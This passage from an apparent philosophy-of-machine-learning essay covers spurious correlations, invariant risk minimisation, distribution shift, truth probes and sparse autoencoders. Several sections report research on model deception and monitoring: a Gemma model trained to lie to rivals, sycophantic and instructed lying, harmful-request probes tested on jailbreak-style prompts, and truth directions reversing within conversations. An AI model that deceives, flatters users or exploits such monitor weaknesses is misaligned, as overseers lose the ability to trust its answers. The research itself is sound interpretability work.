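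The network scored 0.931 on new X-rays from the same two hospitals and 0.815 on X-rays from Indiana. A rule that ranked patients only by their hospital scored 0.861 on the X-rays from the first two. A network could easily have used the hospital as a clue, since a second network, trained to recognise where an X-ray came from, correctly identified the source of more than 99.9% of the images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. One of the second network's clues was a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to mark left and right.

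To test whether networks use such differences, Zech and colleagues assembled training data in which 5% of patients overall had pneumonia, but the rate differed between the two hospitals.

| Pneumonia rate in training (Mount Sinai / NIH) | Score at the same two hospitals | Score in Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| 5% / 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 9% / 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 9.9% / 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |

As the hospital became a stronger predictor of the disease, the network did better on patients from those hospitals and worse on patients in Indiana. The Indiana scores are imprecise because only 39 of the X-rays there showed pneumonia, but the contrast with the first column is too large to be due to chance.

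Part of the original difference between the hospitals has a real-world reason. Most of the Mount Sinai X-rays came from portable machines, which staff used for inpatients too unstable to go to the radiology department, while all the Indiana patients were outpatients. Another part is an artefact of data collection, because Mount Sinai X-rays were labelled as showing pneumonia even when a radiologist had mentioned it only as a possibility.

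A purer example of a narrow correlation comes from inside Mount Sinai. Among patients who had portable X-rays, 41.1% of those on the wards had pneumonia, compared with 32.8% in the emergency department. The two departments used machines from different manufacturers, and a network distinguished their images without error. An image that looks like it came from a ward machine is therefore a weak sign of pneumonia, as long as the hospital keeps this arrangement. This sign would still be of little use to a doctor, because she already knows which department her patient is in, and that knowledge is part of what Dretske calls k.

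Choosing similar hospitals does not reliably remove such clues. *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal* describes networks that lost half their predictive performance when tested on X-rays from a new hospital system. Networks trained on X-rays from a single region did well on new images from that region and poorly on images from elsewhere.

A correlation can hold in nearly every hospital and still be a shortcut. Doctors treat a collapsed lung by inserting a tube into the chest, so tubes are common in X-rays of collapsed lungs, and Zech and colleagues warn that a network may learn to detect the tube instead. This correlation is geographically widespread because the treatment is standard, but its domain leaves out patients who haven't been treated yet, who most need a diagnosis.

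### Looking for relations that stay the same

If narrow correlations change from place to place, comparing places might reveal them. Ordinary training discards the information needed for this comparison, because engineers pool examples from all sources and shuffle them before minimising the average error, a method called empirical risk minimisation. Arjovsky and colleagues proposed treating the sources as separate environments and looking for features that have the same relation to the label in all of them, a method they called invariant risk minimisation.

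Let Φ be the part of a network that turns a picture into features, w the part that turns features into an answer, and Rᵉ the average error in environment e. The objective is

min over Φ and w of Σₑ Rᵉ(w∘Φ), subject to w ∈ argminᵥ Rᵉ(v∘Φ) for every training environment e.

The sum is there to make answers accurate, as in ordinary training. The condition requires the same w to be the best way to use the features in each environment separately.

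Suppose that the pictures from each of two countries include equal numbers of cows and camels. In the first country, 80% of the cows and 20% of the camels stand on grass. In the second, 90% of the cows and 10% of the camels do. A network that receives only the background should give a picture with grass a probability of 0.8 of showing a cow in the first country and 0.9 in the second. No single w is best in both countries, so the background fails the condition. Body shape meets the condition if a given shape makes a cow equally probable in both countries.

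The condition is hard to compute, so Arjovsky and colleagues replaced it with a penalty:

min over Φ of Σₑ [ Rᵉ(Φ) + λ‖∇_{w|w=1} Rᵉ(w·Φ)‖² ].

Here w is a number that scales the network's outputs, and the penalty measures how fast the error in each environment would change if w changed. Ordinary training on the pooled pictures would give a green background a probability of 0.85. The error would then fall in the first country if the answers were less confident and in the second if they were more confident, so both contribute to the penalty. The number λ sets the weight of the penalty.

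In their main test, the researchers labelled handwritten digits by whether they were below 5, then flipped a quarter of the labels, so that a digit's shape predicted its label only 75% of the time. They also coloured the digits so that colour agreed with the label 80% of the time in one training environment and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test. Colour was therefore the stronger predictor in training, but only the correlation between shape and label still held in the test. Ordinary training gave an accuracy of 87.4% on the training environments and 17.1% on the test, while invariant risk minimisation gave 70.8% and 66.9%.

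### Invariance and Millikan's reasons

A correlation can vary in strength from place to place and still hold for the same reason. The bacterial compass might work more often in a calm gulf than on a coast with strong currents, although it works for the same reason in both. Invariant risk minimisation would penalise reliance on the compass because its reliability varies, but Shea's 2018 definition would still include the correlation because its direction and the reason for it stay the same.

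An even stricter version of invariance treats every example as its own environment. *Learning explanations that are hard to vary* (2020) explains that a single dataset would then be enough to show that grass isn't part of being a cow, because grass predicts cows in only 80% of the pictures. But the same standard could discard the features of cows if some pictures had the wrong label. Millikan meant her account to allow imperfect signs, and this standard allows few of them.

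Conversely, a narrow correlation can look invariant. If photographers in both countries show cows on grass 85% of the time, comparing the countries won't show that the correlation is narrow. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) makes the general point that a spurious feature can pass as invariant if the environments do not vary the right factors. Arjovsky and colleagues note that two random halves of a dataset are useless as environments, and that splitting the data by an arbitrary variable may create new spurious correlations.

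Their theory also sets a demanding ideal, a predictor that is invariant across every environment one could create by interfering with anything except how the label depends on its causes. A predictor can meet this ideal only if it relies on direct causes of the label. Most natural signs, however, are effects of what they signify. A quail causes its track, and in some possible environments pranksters press quail tracks into the snow everywhere. By this standard no track could be a reliable sign of quail, much as on Dretske's definition before he added channel conditions. Millikan's domains avoid this result because they include only cases in which the usual reason operates.

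A character in the closing dialogue of *Invariant Risk Minimization* suggests that because people label pictures by looking at them, the picture is a cause of the label. On this view, body shape still counts as an invariant feature, but it predicts the annotator's answer, which matches the animal only where annotators are reliable.

### Results since 2019

In the first large comparison, *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020), no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average. The study trained 45,900 networks with nine methods on seven collections of images, testing each network on an environment left out of its training. Ordinary training averaged 67.0% accuracy and invariant risk minimisation 66.0%.

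The coloured digits show one reason for the difference from the original result. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz chose settings such as λ using only data from the training environments, the two methods scored 52.0% and 51.8%. When they used data from the test environment instead, the scores were 58.5% and 70.2%. The second method could find the wider correlation, but the researchers needed examples from outside the training environments to recognise when it had.

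There are also theoretical reasons to doubt invariant risk minimization. *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?* (2021) describes a simple setting in which the method selects an invariant predictor that does worse in new environments.

Grunenwald and colleagues (2026) clarified when invariant risk minimisation helps. They built nine tasks from book reviews, news articles and film descriptions, using each of their three processes to create a misleading clue. The clue varied in strength between two training environments and was reversed in the test. The method beat ordinary training on all nine tests by 6.9 to 58.1 percentage points, but scored 2.2 to 11.7 points lower on data like the training data. Its advantage had no basis if the clue was equally strong in both environments.

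They also used real biographies, in which gender correlates with profession. They resampled these so that gender matched the stereotype for 99% of people in one training environment and 80% in the other, then reversed the correlation in the test data. Average accuracy rose from 43.35% with ordinary training to 78.78%. These are large gains, but the researchers knew which correlation would fail and built environments that exposed it. They trained only the last layer of the network.

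The gains are usually smaller when nobody designs the environments around a known clue. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) cites a study of natural language inference in which the method added little to ordinary training. According to *Is Spurious Correlation Removal Always Learnable?* (2026), simple clues that change sharply, such as colour, are easier to remove than subtle ones spread over many features. In its experiment with coloured digits, the advantage over ordinary training shrank from 3 points with 500 examples to 1 point with 2,000.

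Other methods that use several environments have similar trouble. *Distributionally Robust Classification for Multi-source Unsupervised Domain Adaptation* (2026) compared methods on three benchmarks with spurious correlations, and some did worse than ordinary training. Several try to make features equally common in every environment, which can preserve features of the background instead of the animal. The paper's own method, which does not match features across environments, beat ordinary training by 38.9 points on pictures of birds with misleading backgrounds.

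Ignoring narrow correlations can also make a model less accurate. In *Escaping the SpuriVerse* (2025), models that process images and text were trained on examples of many different spurious correlations. They became more accurate on kinds of spurious correlation they hadn't seen, but less accurate on ordinary pictures, as we would expect if context is usually a good guide. For example, a farmer who wants to count the cows in her own fields has no reason to ignore the grass as evidence.

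In *Against All Likelihood*, Lopez-Paz (2026), one of the inventors of invariant risk minimisation, concedes that the evidence that it was better than ordinary training "was limited". He still defends invariance as a better guide to truth than probability. He also accepts that there is no general recipe for choosing the environments, so someone must already have an idea of what might vary.

### Norton's material theory of induction

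The philosopher John Norton's theory of induction would explain why no recipe exists. He holds that what makes an inductive inference good is always some fact about the subject matter, not a general rule. Norton (2020), in *Author's responses*, illustrates this with the chemist Marie Curie, who examined a few crystals of radium chloride, found that they resembled those of barium chloride, and concluded that all radium chloride crystals do. The inference was good because crystallographers had found that a substance generally has a characteristic crystal form. Curie's sample was also tiny, in Paris and prepared by her, but no fact supported extending any of these properties to all radium chloride.

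In a training set of cow pictures, the cows have a similar shape and stand in pasture, and the pictures may share a magazine's logo. The rule "what has held so far will continue to hold" applies equally to all three correlations. How far each one extends depends only on facts about inheritance, farming and publishing, respectively.

Norton's facts can be as local as Millikan's reasons. After a critic objected that Curie's conclusion was too sweeping, Norton restricted it to samples "prepared under comparable conditions", and he admits that this phrase refers only vaguely to great complexity. The temperature, the rate of evaporation and the walls of the vessel might all matter. The restriction works like the boundary of a domain and is just as hard to specify.

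Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz reach a compatible conclusion from their experiments. Every method assumes that something stays the same across environments, and they think these assumptions cannot be tested in advance. If Norton is right, each assumption will be true of some subjects and false of others, so it would be more surprising for one method to win on all seven image collections than for the methods to nearly tie, as they did.

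Norton also holds that a scientist's inference can be good even if she doesn't know the fact that supports it or can't state it. He is writing about scientists, but the same would apply to a network's answers if those count as inferences. Inferring a cow from a green background would then be reasonable on grazing farms and a fallacy on the beach, although the network performs the same computation in both places.

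### Can training be sensitive to reasons?

A training program receives pictures and labels, and sometimes the name of the environment, but not the reasons for the correlations among them. Snow predicts quail in the two forests for different reasons, but if both forests yielded the same pictures, training from the same random starting weights would produce identical networks. In this strict sense, training is sensitive only to correlations. Stegmann made the same point about animal learning and evolution, so this limitation is not unique to networks.

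The reason for a correlation still affects training indirectly, through the data it produces. In a sample of 10,000 independent examples, chance alone will almost never produce a correlation of 0.3, so if a network relies on a correlation that strong, the correlation almost certainly holds for a reason. The reason may be only a photographer's habit. If the correlation is equally strong in pictures from twenty unconnected photographers, one person's habit can't explain it, but a custom that all twenty share still could. Larger and more varied datasets can rule out particular explanations in this way, but only those that would have made the collected examples different.

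Even when the data contain the necessary exceptions, a network may not learn from them. Lopez-Paz suggests that networks quickly learn a simple pattern that fits most examples and then memorise the rest. Suppose 900 of 1,000 cows stand on grass. A network can use background colour to classify the 900 and memorise the other 100 pictures. Its training error is then zero, so no errors remain to drive changes to the weights, and the network will still misclassify a new cow on a beach.

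People currently supply much of the sensitivity that networks lack to whether a correlation holds for a reason. Zech and colleagues noticed the differences between the two departments' X-rays only when they looked through the images themselves, and then learned that the machines came from different manufacturers. They could not have learned this from any score on held-back X-rays from Mount Sinai.

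Language models complicate the question because their training texts contain explanations as well as correlations. Lopez-Paz quotes the computer scientist Judea Pearl's remark that a model can cite causal information from its training text without experiencing the underlying data. A model trained on books about farming can explain that cows stand on pasture because they eat grass, and can infer that the correlation won't hold in a barn.

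Lopez-Paz proposes using such knowledge by asking a model the same question from several perspectives and keeping what the answers have in common. He presents this as a sketch, without experiments, and acknowledges that the method cannot expose an error shared by the model's whole training corpus. Training responded only to correlations among words, but the trained model can still use what those words describe to work out where a correlation will stop holding.

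## What information does a feature carry after the distribution shifts?

A frozen network's features respond to any given input the same way after a distribution shift, but those responses can indicate something different. Machine-learning researchers classify distribution shifts by which probabilities change. They usually apply this classification to whole inputs, but a shift of one kind in the inputs can be a shift of another kind in a feature.

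### Covariate shift, label shift and concept shift

Let x be an input, such as a photograph, and let C be a property that someone wants to detect, such as showing a quail track. There are two ways to break down the probability of x and C together:

P(x, C) = P(x) × P(C | x) = P(C) × P(x | C).

The standard types of shift differ in which of these factors change.

| Type | Changes | Stays the same | Example |
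|---|---|---|---|
| Covariate shift | P(x) | P(C given x) | The ranger's colleague takes pictures in all seasons |
| Label shift | P(C) | P(x given C) and P(x given not-C) | Quail become rarer, but tracks of each kind look as they did |
| Concept shift | P(C given x) | Nothing in particular | Pheasants arrive, and their tracks look like quail tracks |

*Binary Quantification and Dataset Shift* (2023), which calls label shift "prior probability shift", notes that the literature often doesn't say what happens to the remaining probabilities. A label shift can easily change P(C | x), for example. Suppose a smudged print is as likely to be a quail's as a hare's when the two animals are equally common. If quail become rare, the same print is probably a hare's.

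Comparing P(C | x) before and after a shift also requires that x can occur both times, which is a problem for photographs because they almost never repeat exactly. *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts* (2026) uses a mathematical method called optimal transport to pair inputs from before the shift with inputs from after it, then compares the labels within each pair.

### From inputs to features

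Let f be the function that gives a feature's value r for each input. Many inputs can share a value. For instance, if we distinguish only between active and inactive, every snowy picture gives unit 17 the same value. To find P(C | r), we add up the probability of C over all the inputs with the value r and divide by the total probability of those inputs:

P(C | r) = Σ P(x) P(C | x) / Σ P(x), where both sums run over the inputs x with f(x) = r.

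P(C | r) is the average of P(C | x) over the inputs x that produce r, weighted by how common each input is. A covariate shift changes how common the inputs are but doesn't change P(C | x) for any input, so P(C | r) can change.

Suppose the toes in each of the ranger's pictures make it clear which animal left the track, so that P(quail | x) is always 1 or 0. The change between the first and second years was a covariate shift, since any given picture would have had the same label in either year. But quail tracks made up a smaller share of the snowy pictures in the second year, so P(quail | unit 17 active) fell from 0.9 to 0.5. An engineer who saw only the unit's activations and the labels would have called this a concept shift. The unit was active on half the pictures in both years, so a record of how often it was active would have shown no change.

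*Class Prior Estimation under Covariate Shift* (2022) examines whether a covariate shift remains one under a less detailed description of the inputs. A feature is such a description, because it discards most of what is in the picture.

No covariate shift can change P(C | r) if every input with the value r has the same P(C | x), since an average of equal numbers doesn't depend on how they are weighted. A unit that responded only to unmistakable quail toes would meet this condition. If two inputs with the value r differ in P(C | x), some covariate shift will change the average, because either input could become more common. But not every shift will. If the colleague had taken twice as many snowy pictures with the same mixture of quail and hares, P(quail | unit 17 active) would have stayed at 0.9. Changes in the weighting can also cancel out.

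Label shift is easier to handle. P(r | C) is the sum of P(x | C) over the inputs with the value r, so if no P(x | C) changes, P(r | C) doesn't either. The same holds for inputs that are not Cs. A label shift in the inputs is therefore always a label shift in the feature, and Bayes' theorem gives the new P(C | r) from the unchanged response rates and the new base rate, which is the share of inputs that are Cs.

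### One unit in three new places

Suppose that unit 30 in the ranger's network responds to prints with three long toes. It fires (has a positive activation) on 90% of quail tracks, missing some smudged ones, and on 5% of hare tracks. Half of the training pictures show quail tracks, so

P(quail | fires) = (0.9 × 0.5) / (0.9 × 0.5 + 0.05 × 0.5) ≈ 0.95.

The correlation holds because quail are the only animals in the forest with feet of this shape. The ranger freezes the network's weights and tests it on three other sets of pictures. The first comes from hikers all over the same forest, and only 1% of the pictures show quail tracks. The second comes from a fenced bird reserve with equal numbers of quail and pheasant tracks, which have the same shape, and no hares. The third comes from a forest in another region with many pheasants and hares but only a few stray quail.

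| Pictures | Mixture of tracks | Quail, before looking at the unit | Quail, if the unit fires | Pheasant, if the unit fires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 50% quail, 50% hare | 50% | 95% | 0% |
| Hikers' pictures | 1% quail, 99% hare | 1% | 15% | 0% |
| Bird reserve | 50% quail, 50% pheasant | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Pheasant forest | 1% quail, 50% pheasant, 49% hare | 1% | 1.9% | 93% |

The hikers' pictures involve a label shift. The other two places involve concept shifts, because a clear three-toed print there could be a pheasant's, whereas in the ranger's forest it was almost certainly a quail's.

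Millikan, Shea and Scarantino did not write about such units, but one can apply their definitions to this one.

| Account | Hikers' pictures | Bird reserve | Pheasant forest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Millikan in 2004 | A sign of quail when a quail made the track | Not a sign of quail | A sign of pheasants, if the correlation need only be usable |
| Millikan's later view, for the network's later layers | A sign of quail when a quail made the track | Not a sign of quail, since the correlation doesn't hold there | Not a sign of pheasants, since training included none |
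| Shea in 2018 | Information about quail | No information about quail | Information about pheasants and, weakly, about quail |
| Scarantino, given the local mixture | 3.9 bits about quail, now 15% probable | 0 bits about quail, still 50% probable | 0.9 bits about each bird, with pheasants 93% probable and quail 1.9% |

On all four accounts, the unit can still carry information about quail in the hikers' pictures, although 85% of its firings there are false alarms. The accounts differ on whether the false alarms carry it too. For Millikan, a firing carries information about a quail only if a quail made the track, so the share of firings that carry it drops from 95% to 15%. On the other two accounts, every firing carries the information because it raises the probability of quail.

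Millikan's 2004 verdict also depends on what she meant by the strength of a correlation. If she meant the degree of coincidence, the 95% is partly due to the ranger's decision to photograph equal numbers of each animal, which doesn't extend to the hikers. If she meant probability-raising, the shape of the birds' feet is a sufficient reason, and it is the same in the hikers' pictures. Stegmann's suggestion that she should require probability-raising gives the more sensible result here, because the unit detects quail as well as before and only the number of quail has changed.

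On Millikan's later view, the relevant frequencies come from the user's samples. For the network's later layers, these are the training pictures, in which 95% of firings were correct. The 95% figure explains why the network still answers "quail" with such confidence, but it is a poor guide to the hikers' pictures. Shea's 2018 account uses the training figure to explain how the network came to rely on the unit and the 15% figure to predict how well it will do now.

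Scarantino adds a distinction from the philosopher Rudolf Carnap. "The evidence supports the hypothesis" can mean that the evidence makes the hypothesis more probable than it was, or that it makes it highly probable. Scarantino calls the first incremental information and the second overall support, and he includes both in a signal's content. Between training and the hikers' pictures, the incremental information a firing carries about quail rises from log₂(0.95 / 0.5), or about 0.9 bits, to log₂(0.154 / 0.01), or about 3.9 bits, while overall support falls from 95% to 15%. The bits increase because a firing could at most double the 50% probability of quail in training, but it multiplies the 1% probability in the hikers' pictures by about fifteen.

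Averaging over all inputs leads to another conclusion, because mutual information, Claude Shannon's measure of average information, falls from 0.62 bits per picture to 0.03. Quail are so rare in the hikers' pictures that there is little uncertainty to remove. Scarantino thinks averages are the wrong measure for natural information, since we want to know what an individual signal carries. The average may be more useful to an engineer deciding whether to keep running the network.

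In the bird reserve, the unit's firing makes no difference to the probability of quail. Millikan's 2004 account places the reserve outside the domain, because quail are no longer the only animals with such feet. A quail's track there still comes from a quail's foot in the usual way. If that connection were sufficient, half of the unit's firings would carry information about quail, although nobody could tell from any of them which bird had passed. Her 2013 appeal to samples has a similar problem, because the training samples are the same wherever the network is used. Her 2017 account solves this problem by adding the condition that an animal must live where the correlation holds.

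In the pheasant forest example, Millikan's later view and Shea's account differ on whether information needs a user. The frozen network has no "pheasant" output and can't learn one. A researcher who labels some of the new pictures can use the unit to find pheasants, so on Millikan's later view the unit's firing can be a sign of pheasants for her but not for the network. On Shea's account, the unit carries the information whether or not anyone uses it.

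The stray quail cause a problem for incremental information. A firing raises the probability of quail from 1% to 1.9%, since quail have three long toes in this forest too. This increase amounts to 0.9 bits, the same as for pheasants and almost the same as for quail in training. Bits alone would suggest that the unit still carries as much information about quail, even though most of its firings now come from pheasants. Only the overall support shows the change, which is a good reason to follow Scarantino in reporting both numbers.

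The three cases also need different repairs. For the hikers, an engineer can correct the network's answers by applying Bayes' theorem with the new base rate. In the pheasant forest, renaming the output "pheasant" would fix most of the errors. In the reserve, changing how the network uses unit 30 won't help it tell the birds apart, so it needs another feature.

### Probes for truth

Researchers often use probes to study features in real networks. If a probe does badly on new data, the activations may no longer distinguish the cases, or they may distinguish them as well as before and only the probe has failed. Researchers can often tell which by fitting a second probe to labelled examples of the new data. If the second probe succeeds, the activations still contain the information.

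Many experiments of this kind concern truth. Researchers give a language model true and false statements and fit a probe that distinguishes them by the model's activations. A statement's truth normally doesn't depend on which collection it is in, so applying the probe to a new collection is a covariate shift.

In an early test using negation, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, rebuilt probes designed by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell and applied them to Meta's LLaMA 30b. Probes trained on statements about animals, cities, companies and other subjects correctly classified 81% to 83% of statements about scientific facts, a new subject. On negated facts, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", their accuracy was only 37% to 41%. About half of these statements were true, so guessing would have scored about 50%. Levinstein and Herrmann then added the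 original scientific facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data and trained new probes, but accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

Levinstein and Herrmann concluded that the probes had probably found something that correlates with truth in the original statements but not in negated ones. For example, a probe that responded to whether the words in a statement usually go together would classify "The earth doesn't orbit the sun" as true. But the results did not show whether the model's activations also contained a better indicator of truth.

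Later work suggests that LLaMA 30b's representations may still have carried information about truth when statements were negated. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements in several ways and fitted new probes to each altered set. They scored the probes on the same scale as the pneumonia networks, where 1 is a perfect ranking, 0.5 is chance and 0 is a fully reversed ranking. For Llama 3.1 8B, a later Meta model, negation did not lower the score of a non-linear probe. They attribute the earlier failure to the trained probe rather than the model's representations, although they did not test LLaMA 30b itself.

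Other alterations did damage the model's features. Typos, added punctuation and unusual word order ("Much to learn, you still have") all lowered the scores of probes fitted to the altered statements. The scores fell further for statements to which the model assigned lower probability. Translation into French or Spanish had a stronger effect, even though the model did not assign lower probability to the translations. The scores fell about as steeply on questions that the model normally answers correctly.

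These probes read the activations only at the end of each statement, so the information might have survived elsewhere in the network. But when Haller and colleagues asked the model whether each statement was true, its answers also got worse as the statements became more unusual. This makes it more likely that the information was lost or had become harder for the model itself to use.

A probe can fail even when the information it was fitted to detect remains in the activations. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) describes the clearest case, a game in which a model is given a secret bit, 0 or 1, and should report it truthfully to an ally and falsely to a rival. Gemma-2-9B, rewarded for playing well, learned to lie to rivals on every test trial. A probe fitted to the true bit on ally trials scored 0.006 on rival trials, so it ranked them almost perfectly in reverse. A probe fitted to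 both kinds of trial scored 1.000 on the same activations.

On ally trials, the true bit and the answer the game requires are always the same. A probe fitted there may be detecting either one, and no number of ally trials could show which. On rival trials the two are opposites, so a probe that scores 0.006 for the true bit must score 0.994 for the required answer. In Millikan's terms, the required answer is a sign of the true bit because of the game's rules, and the domain of that correlation is the ally trials.

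The second probe had about twice as many examples as the first. The prompt also stated the bit, so the probe may have detected a copy of the prompt rather than anything like a belief. In a version where the model had to infer the bit, no model that Jayabahu tested deceived reliably. But the first probe's low score was clearly no evidence that the model had lost the information.

Jayabahu also found that fitting new probes can mislead. New probes, each fitted to the ally trials under one of 14 instructions to Llama 3.1 8B, scored between 0.080 and 1.000 on rival trials. A single probe, fitted once under another instruction and not refitted, scored between 0.875 and 1.000. Under one instruction, the new probe scored 0.080 and the fixed probe scored 0.986, although both were perfect on ally trials. A new probe is therefore a fair test only if it is fitted to examples that include the kind of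 case being tested. The probes in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle* met this condition, because each was fitted and tested on statements altered in the same way.

### One direction for truth or several?

*The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks* (2025) found that truth probes fitted to one task usually fail on others and that their directions in activation space have little in common. The paper presents this as evidence against a universal direction for truth. But a probe fitted to a single task might miss a general direction for the same reason the ally probe missed the secret bit.

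*The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (Ying, Ravfogel et al., 2026) tested this in Llama 3.3 70B with five types of truth (true by definition, empirical, logical, fictional and ethical) and two kinds of lying. In the first kind, sycophantic lying, the model changes its answer to agree with the user. In the second, a prompt tells the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement goes against what the user expects. Probes fitted to any one type of truth worked well on the other four but scored only about 0.55 on the two kinds of lying. A probe fitted to the second kind of lying scored about 0.28 on ordinary truths. A probe fitted to all the datasets together did well on every one, so the information was present but the narrower probes did not detect it.

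But the general direction may be of little use to the model. The researchers used steering, which adds directions to the activations while the model is running. Directions specific to one type of truth made the model more confident in correct answers, whereas the general direction made its performance slightly worse. So a direction can be a reliable sign of truth for a researcher even if the network's later layers use other directions, much as the researcher with the mountain pictures could read altitude from unit 17 while the final unit used it for quail.

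### Sparse autoencoders

A probe detects a property that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that finds features without labeled examples. It has many thousands of units, called latents, and represents a layer's activations as a combination of the few that are active. A latent often responds to something people can name, such as mentions of living rooms. Researchers hoped that probes built from a handful of latents would rely on relevant concepts and so keep working after a shift.

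In *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) compared probes built from sparse autoencoder latents with standard probes that read all the activations of Gemma-2-9B. For eight tasks, they fitted both kinds of probe to ordinary examples and tested them on 300 altered ones, which were, for instance, translated into another language or had cartoon characters in place of historical figures. The probes built from latents often did worse than the standard ones.

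The probes may have scored lower after the shift because they used irrelevant latents. To test this, the researchers had another AI model rank the latents by relevance and removed the lowest-ranked ones. This raised the score by 0.024 on one task and 0.052 on another, much less than the shift had lowered it. Relevant latents could also have stopped working. One latent identified sentences that mention a living room with a score of 0.99 in English but only 0.64 in French. When the researchers translated the phrase into 15 languages, the latent was most active on the English version and inactive on the French.

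In this case the feature failed, and no new way of reading that latent could have detected mentions of a living room in the French sentences. This follows from the formula for P(C | r). Whether a sentence mentions a living room is as clear in French as in English, so translation is a covariate shift. But translation adds many sentences about living rooms to those that do not activate the latent, so its inactivity no longer indicates that a sentence doesn't mention one. Other activations may still have contained the information, since ordinary probes generally did better on the altered examples.

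In 2025, Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind obtained a similar result with requests for harmful help. They trained probes on 4,046 prompts and tested them on 3,850 from other collections. Some of the new harmful prompts included text meant to trick the model into complying, of kinds absent from the training prompts. Some of the new harmless ones quoted a harmful request but asked the model only to do something like repeat it in capitals. An ordinary linear probe scored 0.999 on the new prompts. A probe that used about 20 latents did almost perfectly on held-back prompts of the original kind but distinctly worse on the new ones.

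To find out what had gone wrong, the team used the autoencoder's latents to reconstruct the original activations and fitted a linear probe to the reconstruction. This probe scored only 0.002 lower than one fitted to the original activations on held-back prompts of the original kind, but 0.048 lower on the new prompts. Training the autoencoder further on chats reduced the second gap to 0.039. So the model's activations still carried information about harmful intent, and the autoencoder had discarded some of it.

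The latents contributed to the linear probe's success, though. In an early version of the data, one of the best latents for separating harmless from harmful prompts responded to question marks. The team realised that only the harmless set contained questions, an artefact of data collection that a linear probe could easily have learned, and removed this and similar differences before the final tests.

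Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected that such tests reveal little about autoencoders. He argued that even a perfect autoencoder might not produce probes that work better on new data. The tests examine whether a classifier generalises better if it depends on a few concepts that people understand. There is reason to doubt this, because a probe that used a single latent for snow, a concept people understand, would have failed in the ranger's second year. How far a feature's correlation with quail extends does not depend on whether people can name what the feature responds to.

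One positive result comes from *Probing the Representational Power of Sparse Autoencoders in Vision Models* (2025), where features from autoencoders did better on new kinds of images than the vision models' original activations.

*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (2026) describes how both tools can fail even though the activations contain the information. A network can represent more concepts than its activations have dimensions, as long as only a few concepts are present at once. In a small example with three concepts, two are active at a time. The training data include the first concept with the second and the second with the third, but never the first with the third. A straight boundary that separates the training examples may then be in the wrong place for the new combination. Autoencoders also failed to recover the concepts in this combination, even when trained with the correct answers.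 Sparse coding, which searches separately for the few concepts that best explain each input, recovered them all.

### When a direction reverses

A language model's input distribution can also shift within a single conversation. The weights stay the same, but earlier messages are part of the input and affect all later activations.

Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, fitted a probe to Gemma 3 27B that separated factual from non-factual answers to yes-or-no questions. They then told the model that it was "opposite day" and to give the opposite of each real answer. After a few examples, the probe scored false answers as more factual than true ones. The probe's direction may have tracked the answer that the model was supposed to give, which is normally the true one. As in the game with allies and rivals,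 the original examples could not distinguish this from tracking the truth.

The researchers therefore fitted a new probe on data that included opposite-day examples, to find a direction that stayed the same under both instructions. They then replayed two conversations to the model, one about whether it was conscious and one in which it came to describe itself as a god while discussing chakras. On basic science questions, the new direction still separated true from false answers. On questions about the topic of the conversation, it reversed, so that false answers scored as more factual. The factual answer is debatable for consciousness, but much less so for chakras. A science-fiction story that the prompt presented more explicitly as a story had a much weaker effect.

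The reversal on opposite day looks like a failure of the first probe, because better examples produced a more stable direction. The reversal in the conversations is more like the pheasant forest, because a direction chosen for its stability came to indicate something else for some questions. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that the model was adapting to a role the conversation called for. If so, the direction may have indicated what a character in that role would treat as true. They did not establish whether some other direction still separated true from false answers on those topics. They also found that steering the model along a direction had dramatically different effects at different points in a conversation, so the later layers did not respond to that direction consistently either.

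## Does a feature's representational content change when its information does?

A feature can lose the information it carried in training as soon as someone uses the network in a new place. On Millikan's theory of representation, it still keeps its content, because a state's content depends on what the systems that use it came to rely on in the past. A feature may therefore go on representing cows where it no longer carries any information about them, and be wrong nearly every time. This result holds for networks only if training can give a feature a function, as natural selection gives one to a part of an animal.

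### Content and past use

Millikan's theory is a form of teleosemantics, the view that content depends on functions. A thing's proper function is the effect that explains why natural selection, or a similar process, favoured earlier things of its kind. Hearts pump blood and make a thumping noise, but only the pumping explains why animals have them. A diseased heart that can't pump still has the function of pumping.

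On this theory, a representation passes between a producer and a consumer whose functions fit together. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives one of Millikan's standard examples, in which a beaver slaps its tail on the water and nearby beavers dive. Diving helped the ancestors of today's beavers only when there was danger, so the splash represents danger. If a beaver splashes at a floating log, the splash is false. Most splashes could be false without changing what a splash represents, because the conditions in which a function succeeded in the past, which Millikan calls Normal, need not be common. For example, very few sperm ever meet an egg, which they must do to perform their function.

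Natural information is factive, so the splash at the log carries no information about danger. Dretske had allowed for such errors by giving representations the *function* of carrying information, but Millikan objected that this can't be a sign's function. A function is one of a thing's effects, whereas a sign carries information because of how it came about. A track carries information about a quail because a quail made it, and nothing the track causes later can change that.

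The argument is sound, but it shows only that the sign itself can't have the function of carrying information. The producer could still have the function of making signs that carry information, because signs are among its effects. An eye, for example, might have the function of producing states that carry information about what is in front of it. Many theorists who speak loosely of a state's function to carry information could adopt this wording.

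### Shea's input condition and Millikan's reply

In 2007 Shea argued that Millikan's theory can't explain why true representations help animals succeed, an objection Peter Godfrey-Smith had first raised in 1996. Artiga sets it out in *Teleosemantics, Infotel-semantics and Circularity*. Suppose we say a frog caught a fly because it correctly represented food. If "represents food" only means that such states led to successful catches when food was there, we have explained a success by citing a pattern of successes. Shea compared this to the doctor in Molière who says a drug makes people sleep because it has a sleep-inducing power.

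Shea's remedy was to require information as well. A state R, on his account, has the content C if:

- R stands between a cooperating producer and consumer;
- R carries correlational information about C, meaning that it raises the chance of C for a common reason within some domain;
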